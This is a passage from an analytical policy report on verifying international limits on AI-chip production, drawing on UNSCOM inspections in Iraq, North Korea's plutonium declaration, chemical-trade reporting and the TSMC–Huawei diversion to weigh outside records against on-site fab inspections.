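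UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with what its hospitals needed. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995), Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so that year's imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, though the medium was guaranteed for only four or five years. Hospitals buy medium in packs of up to 1 kg because it spoils soon after opening, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg.

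Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in regions where riots later destroyed it and the paperwork. It then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents it had offered as proof of delivery.

On 1 July 1995, after more than four years of denial, Iraq acknowledged an offensive biological weapons programme. According to a US intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, the evidence about growth medium forced this admission. Iraq still denied having put the agents into weapons. It dropped that denial in August, after General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM then collected more than half a million pages of documents from a chicken house on his farm, according to the *Report of the Secretary-General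 on the status of the implementation* (October 1995).

The comparison had therefore pointed to the right conclusion, and an outsider could largely have made it from trade records and hospital statistics. But it couldn't show what Iraq had made or how much was left. Inspectors had far more access than any outside count would give them, and they still didn't finish answering those questions. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), issued more than seven years after the work began, contains the last full balance. The table sets out Iraq's account of the four main types of medium, in kilograms.

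| Medium | Acquired | Used for weapons agents | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | Gap in Iraq's account | UNSCOM's minimum unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 0 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 0 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 1 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 0 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures balance to within a kilogram, which is suspicious because inspectors were dealing with opened and mislabelled containers, and Iraq admitted that it had worked out the amounts used from its claimed output. The clearest case is peptone, a growth medium. Iraq claimed to have lost nearly 16 times as much of it as it used, mostly to thieves who broke into a school where it had stored the peptone. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any, and thought that someone had calculated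 the loss to bring the balance to zero.

A chip verifier should also be wary of accounts that balance too closely. The memory account in the previous section had a standard error of 178,000 stacks. If an honest state's figures differed from the verifier's estimate only because of that error, the two would agree to within 1,000 stacks less than once in 200 years. A match that close suggests that someone knew the verifier's estimate in advance.

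UNSCOM calculated its minimum figures differently and included at least 600 kg of imports that Iraq had left out. The amount imported was, in UNSCOM's words, "the only fixed point" in the balance, because suppliers could confirm much of it.

### Iraq's missiles

The missile accounts show even more clearly how much outside records matter. Iraq had imported 819 missiles from a single supplier, which gave UNSCOM delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. By November 1997, the inspectors had effectively accounted for 817 of them. No foreign company had a list of the missiles that Iraq built itself. In 1999, UNSCOM still couldn't establish a balance of their major parts or verify what had happened to seven missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed. A verifier would face much the same problem with a state that makes its own accelerators.

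Iraq had also overstated how many missiles it had destroyed. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 the previous summer without inspectors present. The true number was 83, according to UNSCOM's October report, and Iraq had inflated the count to conceal that it was making its own engines.

Iraq's opening stock was also in doubt. In July 1998, inspectors found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, Iraq could have had thousands more bombs at the start of the 1990s than anyone had counted. An Iraqi official took the document back from the chief inspector. UNSCOM concluded that the discrepancy invalidated the starting point of its accounting for chemical weapons.

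None of this proved that Iraq still had the missing items. After the 2003 invasion, American-led teams searched the country and found no stockpiles of biological weapons. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a report by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, explains that Iraq had made a full accounting impossible by secretly destroying weapons and records. A state that had scrapped 50,000 accelerators but kept no proof could likewise remain under suspicion for years.

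### Plutonium in North Korea

North Korea's first nuclear declaration failed within months because inspectors could compare it with physical evidence. The IAEA's *Report dated 16 September 1993 by the Director General on the implementation* (1993) says that North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992 and that inspections began the same month. North Korea presented less than 100 grams of plutonium and the liquid waste from making it, and declared that both came from a single round of processing in 1990.

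Plutonium comes in several isotopes, atoms of slightly different weight, and their proportions depend partly on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. If the product and the waste had come from the same batch of fuel, their isotope proportions should have matched. They didn't, which indicated that North Korea had separated some plutonium it hadn't declared. The IAEA couldn't tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

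To find out, the agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection, which can go beyond declared sites (IAEA records). The IAEA says it later offered arrangements to protect any military secrets at the two sites, without success. *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that by May 1994 the agency was warning it might lose the ability to verify whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from a reactor. The question was still unsettled when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

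North Korea supplied every number in this case, but it also handed over material that provided independent evidence, without foreseeing how much a laboratory could learn from it. Isotopes can't be used to check accelerator production, but rejected packages and die numbers might serve a similar purpose. If a state claimed 100,000 rejects from a year's production, for example, the dies inside them should come from lots spread across that year. Someone who filled the scrap store with old or faulty dies might forget to match that spread.

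### Trade in dual-use chemicals

Independent records can also disagree for years even when no one has cheated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report their yearly imports and exports of certain chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Each shipment should therefore appear in two governments' declarations, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons compares.

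The two states' figures often differ. One state may count a shipment in December and the other in January, or one may count goods that only pass through a free port. They may also treat mixtures differently. For the chemicals under the lightest controls, the organisation looks into differences above 30 tonnes, mostly by writing to both governments. This requires no site access but can leave a difference unresolved for a long time. In 2008, more than ten years after the convention took effect, member states adopted voluntary guidelines on what to count as an import or an export.

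There is a steady supply of mismatches here, rather than a single gap like Iraq's 17 tonnes. Most are presumably innocent, but a real diversion could hide among them. HBM records could have the same problem if South Korea counted stacks when they left the factory and China counted them when they cleared customs. Negotiators would need to agree on what to count and when before the first declaration, because independent records help much less if the two sides count different things.

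### TSMC dies at Huawei

The chip industry has had one large diversion. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export rules. In October 2024, the teardown firm TechInsights opened a Huawei 910B accelerator and found a logic die that TSMC had made. The design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

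CSIS later put the quantity at more than 2 million dies, and other estimates are close to 3 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million accelerators before packaging losses. The invented state declares that many accelerators in a year.

No count seems to have revealed the diversion. TSMC's sales could balance because a customer had ordered and paid for every wafer, even though the named final user was false. Someone making a comparison like UNSCOM's might have raised the alarm by asking what a company of Sophgo's size would do with so many large AI dies. Memory sales might also have exposed the diversion, since Huawei relied on foreign HBM, but nobody appears to have been comparing HBM sales with China's accelerator production at the time.

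Instead, someone bought a Huawei accelerator and looked inside. That required no access to a fab or help from Huawei, but it happened only after TSMC had made a very large number of dies, and it was possible only because Huawei sells its accelerators.

### Why false records are hard to maintain

A state that makes its books agree in one year, as in these cases, has to keep them consistent in later years. A ministry that hides 50,000 accelerators must also leave their dies, memory and substrates out of the next year's opening stocks, and later entries have to fit all the earlier false ones.

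Iraq repeatedly failed to keep its accounts consistent. When it admitted to having biological weapons, it listed bombs and warheads that it had previously declared as chemical ones. UNSCOM noted that its chemical accounts then no longer added up. Iraq also declared 47 mobile storage tanks, while an internal report from 1990 mentioned 70. Nobody had thought to disguise the drum sizes, which undermined the story about hospitals.

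A verifier can make such slips more likely by asking for details as well as totals, such as the maker's part number for each batch of substrates or the date each delivery arrived. An honest plant can report these with little effort, but a dishonest one has to invent thousands of them and make them match the records of suppliers it doesn't control.

The people who keep the false books are also a risk to the state. Suppose 500 of them know enough to expose the scheme, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one talks is about 40% in the first year and 92% over five years. These inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. In a state where everyone fears the same security service, they may all stay silent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly considers the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear,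 because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

Foreign intelligence can help find undeclared production when no insider reports it. Baker describes how national agencies pass tips about suspected secret sites to nuclear inspectors, who then investigate. For chips, a tip might concern an unexplained building with a fab's power supply, or a purchase of packaging machines by a company that doesn't package anything. The tip only has to identify a plant that the accounts leave out, not how many accelerators are missing.

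UNMOVIC's conclusion that Iraq could not hide its programmes entirely from effective and comprehensive inspection gives some support to this more hopeful reading. But those inspectors could in principle go anywhere at any time, and a verifier without access to the sites would find fewer of the contradictions. We also know only about the deceptions that were discovered.

A deception that is eventually discovered may still last long enough to be worthwhile. Iraq kept up its denial for more than four years under some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted. An AI chip hidden for that long could do most of its useful work before anyone found it.

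## What still needs people on site

A state that declares 1,000,000 accelerators is making four claims: the listed chips exist, they have the features the agreement requires, the declared fabs made no others, and no undeclared fab is operating. Outside counts can provide strong evidence that the listed chips exist, but almost no evidence about undeclared fabs.

| Claim | What outside counts can show | What they leave open | Who could settle it |
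|---|---|---|---|
| The declared chips exist | 920,000 of the invented state's chips have replied | Whether the other 80,000 exist, and whether a real accelerator sent every reply | Inspectors in data centres and warehouses |
| They have the agreed features | A valid certificate and the firmware version | Whether the silicon matches the agreed design | A laboratory with sample chips |
| The total is complete | An upper limit from memory and packages | Small omissions, and larger ones that every record shares | Inspectors at the plants |
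| No undeclared fab operates | Very little | Nearly everything | Equipment suppliers and intelligence agencies, then inspectors |

Inspectors can check finished chips without visiting a fab, so a state that bars them from its fabs could still agree to those checks. Barring them mainly makes it harder to verify that the declared total includes every chip produced.

### Random checks on declared chips

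Baker gives a formula for the size of the random checks described earlier, in which inspectors ask to see chips from the declaration. If *M* of the *N* declared chips are missing, the number of checks needed for a probability *p* of finding at least one gap is

log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *M*/*N*).

Each check has a 1 − *M*/*N* chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *n* gives the formula. Baker then multiplies the result by the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the exercise.

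The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that is missing. Suppose 10,000 of the invented state's 1,000,000 declared chips are missing. For a 90% chance of noticing, inspectors need log(0.1) ÷ log(0.99) = 229.1 checks, which rounds up to 230. They would need 2,302 checks if only 1,000 chips were missing, and 22 if 100,000 were missing. Baker's own example is deliberately extreme. It assumes 2.5 billion relevant chips in the world and a violation that needs 10,000 of them, and would take about 580,000 checks a year.

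Attestation greatly reduces this work. If all 10,000 missing chips are among the 80,000 that have never replied, inspectors who sample only from those 80,000 need 18 checks instead of 230. They should still check some of the chips that have replied, in case some keys are not in real accelerators. A site manager could also claim that a chip chosen for inspection left the day before, so Baker suggests a minimum period for which a site must hold chips before shipping them on.

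The formula can't be used for undeclared chips, because *M* counts only false entries on the list. If the invented state declared 1,000,000 real chips and hid another 200,000, *M* would be zero. The formula would then divide by log(1), which is zero, so no number of checks would be enough.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to look up the chips they see on site, as they would a chip from the grey market. Baker describes inspections of this kind in server rooms, where inspectors count the chips and read some of their identifiers. These inspections would catch undeclared accelerators among declared ones, but not accelerators in a building the inspectors never enter. The same method can work in a fab, since every logic die has to be made in one.

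### Checking the chips against the agreed design

A chip with a hidden flaw in its silicon could send the same signed reply as a sound one, so attestation alone can't prove that a chip has the agreed features. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contains a detailed plan for checking this during production. The plan covers a proposed "guarantee processor", a security chip that would sit beside the AI chip and make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done or will do.

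Under the plan, an international body or the main rival states would oversee every facility involved in production, using cameras and on-site staff, for example one person from each major bloc at any time. The fab might lock its machines to the approved design, so that changing the design would need a representative's permission. An organisation other than the maker would test every guarantee processor. Each production line's chips would go to test sites chosen at random, which would make it hard to send bad ones to a friendly laboratory.

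About 1 finished device in 1,000 would then face much harsher tests. Testers would try to tamper with it to see whether it disables itself, and would image some of the chips in great detail. If 1,000 bad devices had slipped through, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The proposal's footnote mislabels this expression as the chance of sampling none, which is really 37%, but draws the right conclusion from it. With 100 bad devices, the chance of sampling at least one falls below 10%, and the laboratory still has to recognise the flaw. That may not be good enough, because the proposal acknowledges that smuggling a powerful AI model out of the system might take only one compromised device. A production count can tolerate a few bad chips much more easily.

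States that couldn't agree on overseers might share the manufacturing instead. In one version, each device would contain two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and would lock down if their outputs differed. A rival that supplied one processor for every accelerator would know how many it had delivered. But the other state could still build accelerators without that processor and hide them, so the rival's count wouldn't prove that the declared total was complete.

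Ilhan and colleagues examined possible attacks on chips from design through manufacturing and found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several overlapping ones, with the strongest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Ranking chips this way could help protect the fab's secrets, because inspectors could concentrate on the security processor and see much less of how the fab makes everything else. Like the other design checks, though, this approach can't reveal chips that a state doesn't present for inspection.

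### Four levels of presence

The table compares four arrangements for testing whether the total is complete. The figures are for the invented state.

| Presence | Records gained | Secrets exposed | Error removed from the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attestations, foreign sales records and the state's own declaration | Few beyond the declared totals | None; detection limit about 101,000 accelerators |
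| Visits to memory and packaging plants only | Stock counts, tested rejects, stacks per accelerator | Memory and packaging yields, customers' orders | Much of the error in stocks and losses; limit perhaps 25,000 |
| Short-notice visits to fabs | Machines, wafers in process, production logs | Machine types, plant layout, sources of spare parts | Unreported machines and wafers at declared fabs |
| Continuous monitoring of fab exits | Every lot of wafers that leaves | Pace of production, average yield | Unreported shipments from declared fabs |

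Visits to memory and packaging plants would probably yield the most information for the least intrusion. Inspectors could count the stacks in storage, test rejected packages and open a few accelerators without seeing the fab's recipes. The estimate of 25,000 assumes that the visits reduce the errors on stacks used and on package survival to half a percent each. A single visit to CXMT's new plant in Shanghai should also resolve some of the uncertainty about China's supply by showing whether its reported capacity of 30,000 "units" a month means wafers or finished stacks. But inspectors at listed plants can't detect dies and memory sent to an unlisted one.

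Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors inside a fab could tell fairly clearly from its lithography machines what kinds of chips it can make. Inspectors could also roughly estimate the fab's maximum output from the number of machines or the floor area, and examine sample chips partway through production.

A ceiling based on floor area is likely to be loose, particularly if the fab also makes phone chips. Random checks on the wafers would be more useful. In the earlier hypothetical scheme, a ministry left 50,000 accelerators out of every domestic record. At 42 working dies per wafer and 25 wafers per lot, the fab would process about 2,000 declared lots and 95 hidden ones in the year. If a wafer spends three months in the fab, about 500 declared lots and 24 hidden ones are inside on any day.

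Inspectors who picked 50 of those lots at random would have about a 90% chance of including a hidden one. To recognise it, they would need a production log that the state had committed to before they arrived. Baker's formula applies here too, but the inspectors are now sampling what is on the factory floor, so hidden production counts towards *M*. The state could still try to move the hidden lots to another room or pass them off as a different product, but it would have little time if inspectors could arrive as quickly as they can at some nuclear plants. Baker notes that states with the IAEA's stronger type of agreement accept certain inspections at two hours' notice, down from 24 hours.

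Fab visits could be expensive if they stopped production. A full inventory of a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks and usually involves a shutdown. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would disrupt about 0.006% of the world's economic output, three times his estimate for nuclear inspections. But he assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting it.

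### Watching what leaves the fab

Monitors stationed permanently at a fab's exits may learn less about how it makes its chips than inspectors who visit the factory floor. In the hypothetical scheme, five or six declared lots would leave each day, along with about two hidden lots a week. Monitors who compared each lot with the state's records would soon notice the extra ones. They might have to distinguish accelerator wafers from others leaving through the same exit, perhaps by die size.

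Counting wafers alone wouldn't be enough, because the state could understate its yield. The 95 hidden lots would raise the year's total from 50,000 wafers to about 52,400. If the state reported all of these wafers but claimed about 40 working dies per wafer instead of 42, the declared number of dies would still look right. To prevent this, monitors could seal each wafer carrier and have colleagues open it at a listed packaging plant, where they would count the finished accelerators. The drawback is that anyone with both the wafer and accelerator totals could work out the fab's average yield, though not where the defects were or how quickly the process had improved.

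There are precedents for permanent monitors at sensitive sites. Wasil and colleagues mention that START I, an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further up the supply chain. According to Baker, it had the IAEA continuously monitor the areas where Iran produced centrifuges and required Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad. Iran accepted this in exchange for benefits such as sanctions relief, and the parties later abandoned the deal.

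To detect a fab that understates its output, Baker would combine exit monitoring with checks on the fab's purchases and instruments on its chip-making machines or their power supply.

A fab could also hide extra machines. Baker proposes that inspectors search for them and compare the building with its declared plans, which might reveal a secret room. He suggests finding undeclared fabs through satellite images, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious places.

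Baker counts at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to possess and use many secret AI chips. He thinks only one is highly reliable, meaning that it seems able to detect at least 90% of attempts. That layer combines instruments on the machines, measures against undeclared machines, random checks on declared chips, and a waiting period before owners can destroy old ones. Without access to the fab, using the instruments and searching for undeclared machines would mostly be impossible. Monitoring purchases from outside would still be useful, because Baker expects every layer to have a significant chance of detecting violations, but he doesn't rate it highly reliable alone.

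His confidence comes largely from the success of similar methods in nuclear arms control. Fabs may be harder to check in some ways, since they make many products and their losses are commercially secret, but there are few of them. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, whereas the IAEA safeguards about 700 nuclear facilities.

### The IAEA at declared and undeclared sites

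The IAEA has a good record at declared nuclear plants. Baker searched a fairly wide range of sources and found no mention of any state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the agency's standard safeguards. There were a few reported diversions of tiny amounts, including in Yugoslavia and South Korea. Iraq planned a larger one after invading Kuwait, but cancelled it when bombing by the American-led coalition accidentally destroyed equipment the plan needed. This record can't rule out a diversion that nobody noticed, especially at the largest plants, where measurement errors are big. Still, it suggests that regular inspections either deter cheating at declared sites or push it elsewhere.

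The IAEA's record at undeclared sites is much weaker. By Baker's count, it has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. Its ordinary procedures were not the main source of discovery in any of them. It learned about the facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers from the Security Council after the Gulf War. In North Korea, laboratory analysis had shown the plutonium declaration was wrong, but American tips led inspectors to the suspicious sites.

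Nearly all these cases involved states without an Additional Protocol in force. This is the stronger type of agreement mentioned above, and Baker knows of no major failure under it. The protocol requires states to declare more places and makes it politically easier to inspect suspicious ones. A state that accepts it can get lighter inspections at its declared plants once the IAEA is confident that it has no secret ones. A chip agreement could similarly offer fewer fab visits to a state that opened its equipment purchases to outside scrutiny.

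If chip producers behaved like these nuclear programmes, permanent monitors at declared fabs would mostly drive cheating to undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this can't happen for now, because a covert fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build. That would make monitors at declared fabs more valuable than inspectors at declared nuclear plants, because a cheat couldn't move production to an undeclared site. The argument seems weaker for a state that already runs its own fabs, because it has experienced engineers and can divert machines. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect covert fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed to break an agreement falls. They suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips.

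### Whether layered evidence is enough

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the best-developed case for layered evidence. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They are meant to show what a state does when it uses thousands of AI chips for months. A verifier who could reliably detect such use might not need an exact production total. A state that hid 50,000 accelerators would still have to run them somewhere, and staff or foreign intelligence might notice.

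Collecting much of this evidence still requires people on site. Someone has to install the devices in data centres and make sure nobody interferes with them, and interviewers need access to the staff. So the layers replace inspectors at fabs partly with people and equipment at data centres. According to the working paper, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Until then, the verifier would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and the paper describes the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

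Outside evidence has worked in arms control, though slowly. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and Russia later developed a missile that violated it. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia about five years after development began, but it probably discovered the violation before Russia gained a substantial advantage. A delay that long could cover most of an AI chip's useful life.

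Koopmanschap and Barten argue for monitoring chip production. They divide the problem into controlling new chips, preventing misuse of monitored chips and finding hidden ones. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. If every new chip enters a monitored site, that search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Without control of production, a state could add to its hidden stock every year. They propose halting production at any fab that can't be tracked. Yet of the eight proposals they compared, six include some tracking of chip production and only three include fab inspections.

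Scher and Thiergart add a practical reason to prefer human inspectors. Many technical methods need years of research, and physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, while remote location checks probably need more secure chips. Scher and Thiergart note that both methods depend on a secure chip supply chain.

Whether inspectors are needed on site depends a good deal on how many hidden accelerators would be dangerous. If the number is several hundred thousand, memory accounts and intelligence might well be enough, provided the state hasn't falsified all its domestic records together. If it is 10,000, that many chips would hardly show up in the remote account for the invented state, and someone would have to watch production. The number is likely to fall as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, so an agreement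 that starts without fab access may need it later.

States have accepted more intrusive inspections in stages before. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Negotiators could begin with inspections at packaging plants and agree in advance what would trigger fab visits, such as a memory surplus that the state can't explain within three months.

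But a right to visit only after an alarm might go unused. The IAEA rarely uses its right to special inspections, because in practice it needs credible evidence of a violation first. It did not carry one out even after Israel bombed a building in Syria that news reports suggested had held a reactor. A fixed quota of routine visits avoids this problem because inspectors can use it without accusing anyone. New START, an American-Russian treaty, allowed 18 inspections a year. Even a few visits a year to each declared fab, on dates chosen by the verifier, would give inspectors a fair chance of seeing hidden wafers in production, because wafers take months to make.
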